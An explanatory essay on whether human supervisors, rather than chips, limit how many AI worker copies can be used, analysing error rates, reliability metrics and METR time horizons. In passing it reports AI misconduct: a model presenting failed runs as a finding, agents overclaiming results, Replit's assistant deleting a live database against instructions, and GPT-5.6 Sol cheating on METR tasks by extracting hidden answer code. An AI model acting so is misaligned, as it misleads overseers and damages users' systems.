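# Human supervision as the limit on how many unreliable AI workers can be used

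## The claim that supervisors, not chips, limit AI workers

AI companies can run many copies of one model on their chips, each working on a separate task such as repairing a program or drafting a contract. The copies make mistakes, so people check their work. Some researchers conclude that the number of AI workers an economy can use depends on how many people are free to supervise them, and that more chips would add little. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the human capacity to verify limits growth across the whole economy. Monperrus (2026) takes the opposite position for software in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that AI reviewers can replace mandatory human inspection of most changes.

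A copy is one running instance of an AI model doing a task, often called an "agent" in the literature. A supervisor is a person who checks copies' work, corrects it or answers their questions, and a reviewer is a supervisor who checks finished work. Review means that a person checks an AI's output before anyone uses it. It does not include machine checks, in which a software test or a second AI model accepts or rejects work without a person.

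### Why the same chips can run many copies

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. To run it, a company loads the weights into the memory of its chips, which then produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chips must read the weights from memory at each step, which is slow, but one reading can serve many requests at once. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates the effect for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model whose weights fill 500 gigabytes. With requests of about 8,000 tokens, total output rises with each extra user until about 870 share the rack. With 25,000 tokens, that number falls to about 130, so copies that must read long documents or histories take up more of the hardware.

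Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* converts computing power into a number of workers without accounting for supervisors. It put the output of OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025 at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at normal speed gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so that output would equal 80 million workers. GPT-5, however, needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's worth of human software tasks, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and only for tasks that the model could do.

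The supply of chips also grows faster than any profession can. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

### How an unreliable copy differs from an unreliable employee

Firms have always employed unreliable people, but their ways of managing them work less well on copies of an AI model. A manager with a careless trainee can have a colleague check the work, correct a mistake and expect it to recur only a few times, and hold the trainee responsible if it keeps happening.

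Copies of one model share the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less able to catch each other's errors than two clerks with different training. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave two-choice questions to ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and had them bet on the answers in a simulated market. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70. If n forecasters make errors with correlation ρ, they carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, or about 1.4 for these ten copies. As n grows, the formula levels off at 1/ρ, also about 1.4 here, and a market of forty copies did no better than one copy alone. Mixing two model families raised the equivalent number of independent forecasters only to a little over two.

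The questions in that experiment were about popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation. Using larger models would not obviously lower it, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. People's errors are not fully independent either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers worked separately from one specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow. Copies of a model therefore differ from people in how strongly their errors are correlated, and the stronger correlation can help a supervisor, who after finding one copy's blind spot knows where to look in all the others.

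Employees also improve with correction, but a copy's weights don't change after the company releases the model. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), today's agents therefore miss almost every chance to learn from use. Developers work around the problem by letting copies save notes for later tasks. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests such methods on 120 chains of five professional assignments, in which later assignments build on earlier ones. The best system, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the chains. Feedback on a failed attempt, with one chance to revise, added a median of 5.3 percentage points across the systems.

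Those scores reflect skill as well as learning, and a failure lowers them further by closing off the rest of its chain. *AhaBench* (2026) isolates learning better by varying the experience models get before a fixed test. Experience helped, but the models lost much of their gain once the hints stopped. If developers solve this problem, copies could overtake employees, because what one copy learns could be shared with all the others. Epoch AI lists such sharing as one reason millions of copies might pick up missing skills very quickly.

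Someone else must also answer for a copy's work because, unlike an employee, it cannot lose a job, a licence or a lawsuit. Monperrus acknowledges the objection that legal and organisational rules assume a named human decision-maker, and would keep human approval for regulated code. Some demand for human sign-off would therefore remain even if AI workers became much more accurate.

### Binding constraints and Amdahl's law

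An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it would raise output and adding more of the other inputs would not. Suppose a bakery's oven holds forty loaves an hour and its bakers can shape a hundred. The bakery would make more bread with a second oven, but not with another baker. With three ovens it could bake 120 loaves an hour, so the bakers would become the constraint. Similarly, a firm with enough chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI worker, but only enough supervisors for 200, gains nothing from more chips. If those numbers were swapped, it would gain nothing from more supervisors. The binding constraint can differ between neighboring firms, and it can change within a year.

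Under Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of parallel computers, the part of a job that is not sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Suppose an AI worker drafts a report in nine hours and checking it takes one more. Nine copies of the worker, splitting the drafting evenly, cut the total from ten hours to two, which is five times faster. Ninety copies cut it to an hour and six minutes, about nine times faster. The hour of checking remains however many copies are added, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. In general, if N workers can evenly split a share p of the job, the speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

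Real teams of copies fall short of even this bound. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) divided tasks among copies in advance and timed them. Extra copies barely sped up tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and the speedup on tasks that split easily was still well below the bound.

Amdahl's law concerns one job of fixed size, and a firm with spare chips can simply start more jobs. The limit carries over only if every extra job brings its own checking with it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a model on that assumption. A task consists of E decisions, and the human effort it needs is

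H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) E

where ν is the share of decisions on which the model cannot guess what the person wants, and the other terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better model shrinks the numbers in the bracket, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. In one of Liang's simulations, human effort fell from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision when a more accurate model that caught most of its own errors replaced a weaker one. One person could then direct more than twice as many copies, so the ratio of copies to supervisors need not stay where it is.

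The proportionality follows from the assumptions, as Liang acknowledges. Machine checks would weaken it by removing much of the need for human inspection. A model that learned during a task could eliminate it, because the person would have less to specify as the work went on.

### The argument in six premises

The case for a supervision limit runs as follows.

1. Present models fail often at real work.
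2. They fail more often on longer tasks.
3. Checking their work takes much human time.
4. One person can check only so much.
5. Machines cannot take over the checking.
6. Leaving the work unchecked does not pay.

It follows that the number of usable copies grows with the number of supervisors and not with the number of chips.

The argument needs all six premises. If copies seldom failed, few people would pay to have them checked. The premise about longer tasks is less obviously necessary, but without it a supervisor could give each copy a week's work instead of an hour's and so have fewer results to inspect.

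Checking can stay expensive even when most of the work is right. A reviewer cannot tell good outputs from bad without looking, so every output takes up review capacity, as *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) observes of software, law and medicine. Epoch AI puts the cost of an hour of debugging by a software engineer at $50 to $100, and the same work by GPT-5 at $1 to $10. If the engineer spent a quarter of an hour reviewing GPT-5's work, the review would cost $12.50 to $25, more than the work itself.

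The fourth premise makes the amount one person can check sound more settled than it is. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), a summary of Catalini's work, describes checking time as fixed by biology. That seems too strong, since better tools can change how much a reviewer has to read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor's presence does not ensure reliable checking, and that long use of AI erodes the skills checking requires. A firm that doubles the number of copies per supervisor may therefore get worse review.

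Most of the dispute is about the last two premises. Monperrus agrees that human review becomes the bottleneck once copies write the code, and argues that other AI models should therefore do the reviewing. Catalini and colleagues distrust that remedy because the models share blind spots. But they also expect firms to release unchecked work, since the firm keeps the gain while others bear part of the harm. On their account, the sixth premise may hold for society but not for the firm that makes the decision.

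### What depends on the claim

Economic growth depends partly on the supply of labour, and companies can double their chips in a year, far faster than the human population can double. If AI copies could fully stand in for workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it ever has. This is the core of the argument that AI could bring explosive growth. The essay *Counting AGIs* notes that the United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would come close to doubling its workforce.

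Today's copies are not that productive without help. If one person could supervise ten of them, a hundred million copies would need ten million supervisors, most of whom would have to leave other skilled work. If the supervision claim is true, running very many copies of present models would not be enough to transform an economy. That would have to wait for better models or better ways of checking them, and forecasts that multiply chips by copies per chip would overstate the usable workforce, possibly by a large factor.

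### Three other explanations for limited use

People who think models lack ability also expect few useful copies, but for a different reason. If no copy can do a task, adding another supervisor doesn't help. Epoch AI notes that there are many such tasks, and that no amount of computing power makes up for the missing skill. The supervision claim is about tasks that copies sometimes get right, where a person can turn unreliable output into usable work. The two explanations overlap, because a more able model usually needs less supervision.

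Demand for AI appears to be growing faster than the capacity to run it, which is evidence against a lack of demand that would leave both chips and supervisors idle. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while its rough proxies for demand grow about tenfold. These figures also count against the supervision claim, because they suggest that chips may run short first. However, token counts measure what customers consume, which can include many tokens used on work that a firm later throws away.

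Slow adoption is the hardest of the three to separate from a shortage of supervisors, because both leave capable models unused. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, and finds that actual use is well below what is possible. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces, which takes time whether or not supervisors are scarce.

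Anthropic's study of itself is a better test, because the company has already reorganised. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 copies of Claude, the company's model, were working six hours for every hour worked by staff. They call human attention the bottleneck, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their copies wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports from the same study that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person.

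Slow adoption can hardly explain those figures, but they do not settle whether supervisors or chips are the limit. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not examine whether idle copies matter to the business. A waiting copy costs little, since the chips can serve other requests. To show that supervisors are the binding constraint, one would need to know how much more accepted work the company would get from another hour of human attention, and how much from another rack of chips.

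## How often present models fail at real work

How much accepted work a firm gets from an hour of human attention depends first on the copies' error rate, which is the share of finished tasks that the person who ordered them would reject. If copies draft 200 contracts and the firm's lawyers would send back 50, the error rate is 25%. That rate depends on the lawyers' standards as well as the model's ability. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9, where a 7 meant the work was useful without edits. In late 2025, models scored at least a 7 on roughly 65% of tasks, so the error rate was about 35% for a customer who would accept a 7. Their chance of scoring a 9, or "superior", never passed 50%, so a customer who required a 9 would have rejected at least half of the work.

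### Quality scores and benchmark results

A model can meet most of the requirements of its tasks and still complete none of them acceptably. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would grade an employee's. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In a pilot experiment, for example, Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying, which would have led anyone who trusted the report to a false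 conclusion.

Newer models scored higher in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives an average of about 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test is small and leaves out work that models can already do. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step, so the models' error rate across everything the staff do must be below 100%.

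Benchmark accuracy, the share of test items a model gets right, can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI's GDPval is among the most realistic benchmarks, with tasks from 44 occupations that take a professional seven hours on average. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, and within months newer models matched the professionals.

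*How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried the models of early 2026 on three tasks from his own job and could use none of the results. When asked to rebuild the website for an economic model, the AI produced a site with many predictions that were far off. When asked to write an article, it made so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. When asked to publish an article, it invented the footnotes. Ho had picked tasks that he expected to be hard. But GDPval also leaves out some of the difficulty of real work, because its instructions give the full context, while at work people often have to find out what the task is.

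### Freelance projects and AI research

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring an error rate. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, including product design, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had earned $143,991 for these projects, according to Scale AI. Forty judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version of each project (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, so Manus succeeded mostly on cheap jobs.

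Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best model's error rate on this kind of work is therefore still almost 59%.

The improvement matters a great deal to a supervisor. If a client inspects every delivery and throws away the bad ones, each accepted project costs on average

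1 / (1 − e)

inspections, where e is the error rate. That comes to 40 inspections for Manus and about 2.4 for Fable 5.2. A perfect model would still cost one inspection per project, unless the client knew it was perfect and stopped looking. Most of the saving that accuracy alone can bring has therefore already happened here, and large further savings would have to come from inspecting less of the work or inspecting it faster.

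Some failures take almost no time to spot. Tech Brew (2025) lists corrupt and empty files among the early agents' submissions, and a simple program can catch those. It also lists missing parts and shoddy or inconsistent material. To notice those, someone has to open the file and know the brief.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed its own researchers' tasks without human intervention. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes summarises these results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

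Some of the other 54% of the shorter tasks also succeeded, after a person stepped in. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. In the November report, OpenAI used an updated method and warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so better models may not explain all of the doubling since March.

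Success varied even more by type of work than by task length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. A manager who knew only the average success rate would check the first kind of work too much and the second too little.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

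A copy can succeed at a task on one run and fail at the same task on the next. The error rate averages over such runs, so it doesn't show whether a model always fails on the same tasks or sometimes fails on all of them. Two other measures do. Pass@k is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If every run succeeds independently with probability p, then

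pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds (pass@5) is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 59%. Pass@k matters to a mathematician who needs one valid proof and has software to check it, while pass^k matters to an airline that uses copies of a model to answer the same refund request from thousands of customers.

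Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. In τ-bench the model serves an airline's customers, and the researchers used 26 of its tasks. Their score for outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

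where p is now the share of runs that succeeded on a given task. A task contributes 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. A hopeless model would get a perfect score, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

The models in the study, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, became much more accurate over that time, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed modest even in the newest models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to attempt a task. The study covers only two benchmarks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that lead the Remote Labor Index.

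The same researchers measured robustness, which is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. A model that drops from 80% to 60% when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75. They reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the names and formats in the data. Most models handled broken tools and new formats well, but many lost accuracy when the instructions were reworded. An error rate measured with a firm's own test instructions may therefore not hold when customers word their requests differently.

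### Two models that each fail on one task in ten

Suppose two models each process 1,000 expense claims and each gets 100 wrong. Model A fails on every claim in a foreign currency and on no others, while model B fails at random. A manager who knows A's weakness can give the 100 foreign-currency claims to a clerk and use the other 900 results without checking them. B's errors could be in any of the claims, so the clerk has to check all 1,000 results.

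If the clerk takes six minutes to read a claim and half an hour to process one from scratch, A takes 50 hours of human time. B takes 100 hours of reading and then 50 hours of redoing. Reading only half of B's claims would save 50 hours, but about 50 errors would pass every check and end up in use.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Succeeds at least once in five runs | 90% | 99.999% |
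| Succeeds in all five runs | 90% | 59% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| Claims the clerk must look at | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human hours | 50 | 150 |

B's one advantage is that extra computing can expose its errors. If the firm runs B three times on every claim, all three runs will be right on about 729 claims and all three wrong on about one. On the other 270, the runs will mix right and wrong answers. The clerk can read just those claims, which takes 27 hours instead of 100. Repeated runs wouldn't expose A's errors, because A would give the same wrong answer each time.

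This works only if a program can compare the answers, as it can with sums of money, and the failures are independent. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, copies of one model tended to be wrong together, so real models probably fall between A and B. A's advantage also depends on someone checking a good deal of work to discover the pattern, and they may have to do so again whenever the developer changes the model.

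B would also need less supervision if it could flag its doubtful results. Rabanser and colleagues call this predictability, and measured it by asking each model after each task how confident it was. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, for example if it is right on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. It is measured as the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give 50%. The paper sums up predictability with the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The score is one minus the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

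For supervision, discrimination matters more than calibration. B could be perfectly calibrated by reporting 90% confidence on all 1,000 claims, but the clerk would still have to read every one. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Relying on a model's own judgement seems particularly unwise in open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise". In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

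### How bad the failures are

A clumsy sentence and a deleted database each count as one failure in an error rate. Suppose 100 tasks out of 1,000 fail. Of these, 97 cost $100 each to redo, and the other three each do $100,000 of damage. The 97 ordinary failures cost $9,700 in total, and the other three cost $300,000. Halving the number of ordinary failures would cut the error rate almost in half but reduce the total loss by less than 2%.

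When experts rated the severity of GPT-5's failures for GDPval in 2025, they judged about 3% of them catastrophic. A failure in that test meant only that the expert preferred the professional's work, so a client might have accepted some of the outputs counted as failures. The catastrophic share was probably higher among outputs that a client would have rejected.

Rabanser and colleagues provide a newer but different kind of breakdown. They had an AI model check the τ-bench conversations for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission or skipping an identity check, and rate the severity of each as low, medium or high. The latest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and high-severity violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem.

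To combine frequency and severity, Rabanser and colleagues give the three severity levels weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. They multiply the chance of a violation by the average weight of violations, then subtract the result from 1. A model that commits medium violations on 2% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits high violations on 1%. They keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average can hide rare disasters. The weights can also understate such disasters, since they make a high violation only four times as bad as a low one, while leaking customers' data could cost an airline thousands of times as much as one wrong baggage fee.

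The severity of a possible error also determines when a person has to check the work. A reviewer can catch a bad draft after it is written, but an agent that acts may do damage before anyone checks. For example, the coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to leave it alone. In Ho's publishing test, the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article, with its garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. Nothing happened, and Ho was watching closely enough to step in. If he had planned to check the article only after the agent finished, he might have been too late.

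### Human error on the same tasks

People make mistakes too, and firms employ them without reading everything they write. A fair comparison would need the human error rate on the same tasks, which is hard to find. The Remote Labor Index can't provide it because its projects are jobs that freelancers had already completed and been paid for. Epoch's test sets its pass mark at the standard expected of an employee, which assumes that employees meet it.

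GDPval comes closest to measuring how often models fail at real work. It compares their work with that of professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. Experts preferred the professionals' work to that of Claude Opus 4.1 in only 52.4% of comparisons. An expert may still find the losing entry usable, so this figure is not an error rate. The experts also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so any error rate on such work depends partly on who judges it.

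Some of the apparent model errors on τ-bench were mistakes by the people who built the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found faults in the other 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set than on the full set.

Human work often needs correcting too, but AI models may respond less well to corrections. Ho says that his own articles usually get many comments from colleagues. He gave the AI copy that wrote his article about forty comments over two rounds, and it fixed some of the problems but introduced new ones.

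Even so, the case for a supervision limit doesn't require copies to be worse than people. Suppose a team writes ten reports a week, and its editor reads them all and sends one back. If copies add another ninety reports with the same error rate, the editor must read a hundred and send back ten in the same working week.

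## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Giving copies longer tasks saves reviewing time only if they succeed at long tasks nearly as often as at short ones, and according to the second premise they do not.

### The compounding law

Suppose a task has N steps, a copy gets each one right with probability p whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Then

success = p^N

If a copy gets each step right with independent probability p = 0.99, its chance of completing a task without error falls below one half at 69 steps. At p = 0.999, this happens at 693 steps, so a copy that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

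Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so it is easier to measure a task by time. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next unit of work, given none so far. If it stays at λ per hour, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h)

where h = ln 2 / λ is the half-life, the length of task at which the copy succeeds half the time. A copy with a half-life of 12 hours has a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour, and the eleventh hour is no more dangerous than the first. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so this copy would complete 25% of 24-hour tasks and 6% of 48-hour tasks.

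*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed this law to explain measurements by METR, a research nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete. Task lengths, and therefore half-lives, are measured in the time a person would need, not the time the copy takes. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds with a given probability, so its half-life is its 50% horizon. If the hazard is constant, the other horizons are fixed multiples of the half-life. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the half-life, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. The copy with the 12-hour half-life would therefore reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

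Ord found the law plausible because a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any one of them could fail the whole. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes an alternative that explains the data about as well. It treats each attempt as a match, like a chess game, between the AI model and the task, with the task's length t as its strength. If the AI model has strength h, it succeeds with probability h / (h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Under this alternative, the AI model fails long tasks more often because they are harder, not because errors accumulate at each step. Cutting a task into short pieces helps a supervisor when errors accumulate, but may not help when the whole problem is too hard for the AI model.

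### Measured time horizons

METR measures a model's horizon by running the model several times on each of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against the time human experts need, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values from METR's data file as of October 2026. The table compares each measured 80% horizon with the one that would follow from the model's 50% horizon if the hazard were constant.

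| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 1.6 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 1.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

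All six models have shorter 80% horizons than a constant hazard predicts, and Claude Opus 4.6's is less than a third of the prediction. The individual figures are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval is 5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon and 27 to 170 minutes for the 80% horizon. The six results are also not independent, because METR measured all the models on the same tasks.

The intervals are wide because METR has few long tasks. It has 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and it timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. With so little data, the estimates also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

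The time horizons of newer models are even harder to measure. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, which includes its figure for Mythos Preview, and it lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 without a horizon. METR (2026) reports a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

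Success declines as tasks get longer, but how steeply is uncertain. In OpenAI's October figures, unaided success also fell, from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones. Under the compounding law, it would have fallen to about 21%. One possible reason for the smaller drop is that researchers choose what to delegate and may hand over only the long tasks that look manageable.

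AI workers are becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length, though. On METR's current fit, the 50% horizon doubles about every 129 days, and the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. Based on the gaps in the table, if these trends continued, leading models would reach an 80% success rate in 9 to 14 months on tasks that today's leading models complete half the time.

### Whether the hazard falls as a task goes on

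An 80% horizon that is too short for the half-life suggests that copies fail early more often than a constant hazard allows. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with the Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

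Because of these results, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and took k to be about 0.6 for most models. Newer models had lower hazards throughout a task, but their k had barely changed. The table shows what k = 0.6 would mean for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success with k = 0.6 |
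|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% |

A supervisor who hands out one-hour tasks would have to reject 14% of the results instead of 6%. Leaving short tasks unchecked would therefore be riskier, but the data give little indication of how much riskier. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve each fitted seven of fourteen models better. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take over 10,000 tasks.

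### What repeated runs add

Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant within each task. Suppose a copy has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It then completes 74.5% of one-hour tasks, 61.5% of two-hour tasks and 51% of four-hour tasks. If the first hour's risk had persisted, it would have completed only 31% of the four-hour tasks. The hazard seems to fall because most hard tasks fail early, so the tasks that remain are nearly all easy.

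Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's results suggest that its tasks are mixed in this way. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and succeeded only some of the time on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a horizon curve alone cannot show that the hazard falls within tasks. The proof assumes a curve of the shape METR uses, tasks whose hazards differ only by a multiplier, and the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks could have produced the curve. If it is more than a quarter, only a rising hazard could have. The ratio is below a quarter for all six models in METR's data above, though only just for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The short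 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore no evidence that a copy's hazard falls as it works. A curve of this kind could never rule out a rising hazard, however many tasks METR added.

Running a copy twice on the same task shows whether the hazard changes during the task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of t hours are as risky as one run of 2t hours. In the mixed example, the copy succeeds both times on 61.5% of one-hour tasks, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one run twice as long because they avoid the more dangerous later hours, and if it falls, they are riskier. In the Weibull case, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals S(2^(1/k) t), so comparing it with the success rate of single runs gives k.

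Zhao applied this to METR's individual runs and found no model for which the data showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older dataset, runs launched at different times gave evidence against any constant or falling hazard. In the newer dataset, nine of ten leading models gave the same kind of evidence in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. The method also assumes that a long task is like a short task that continues for longer. If every part of a long task is harder, success would drop in the same way even if the hazard didn't change during the work. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test copies on the same task at several lengths.

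The answer affects how a supervisor should work. If the hazard falls, a copy that has gone eight hours without a fatal error deserves more trust than a fresh one, and restarting it would bring back the riskiest period. If the hazard rises, the supervisor should step in sooner. If the tasks simply differ, finding out which ones the model can do would help most. Zhao's results suggest that the case for a falling hazard is weak, but they do not yet establish either of the other explanations.

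### Errors that copies notice and repair

Under the compounding law, any single error makes the whole task fail. In practice, a copy may run a test, see it fail and fix the bug, so the error only adds time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

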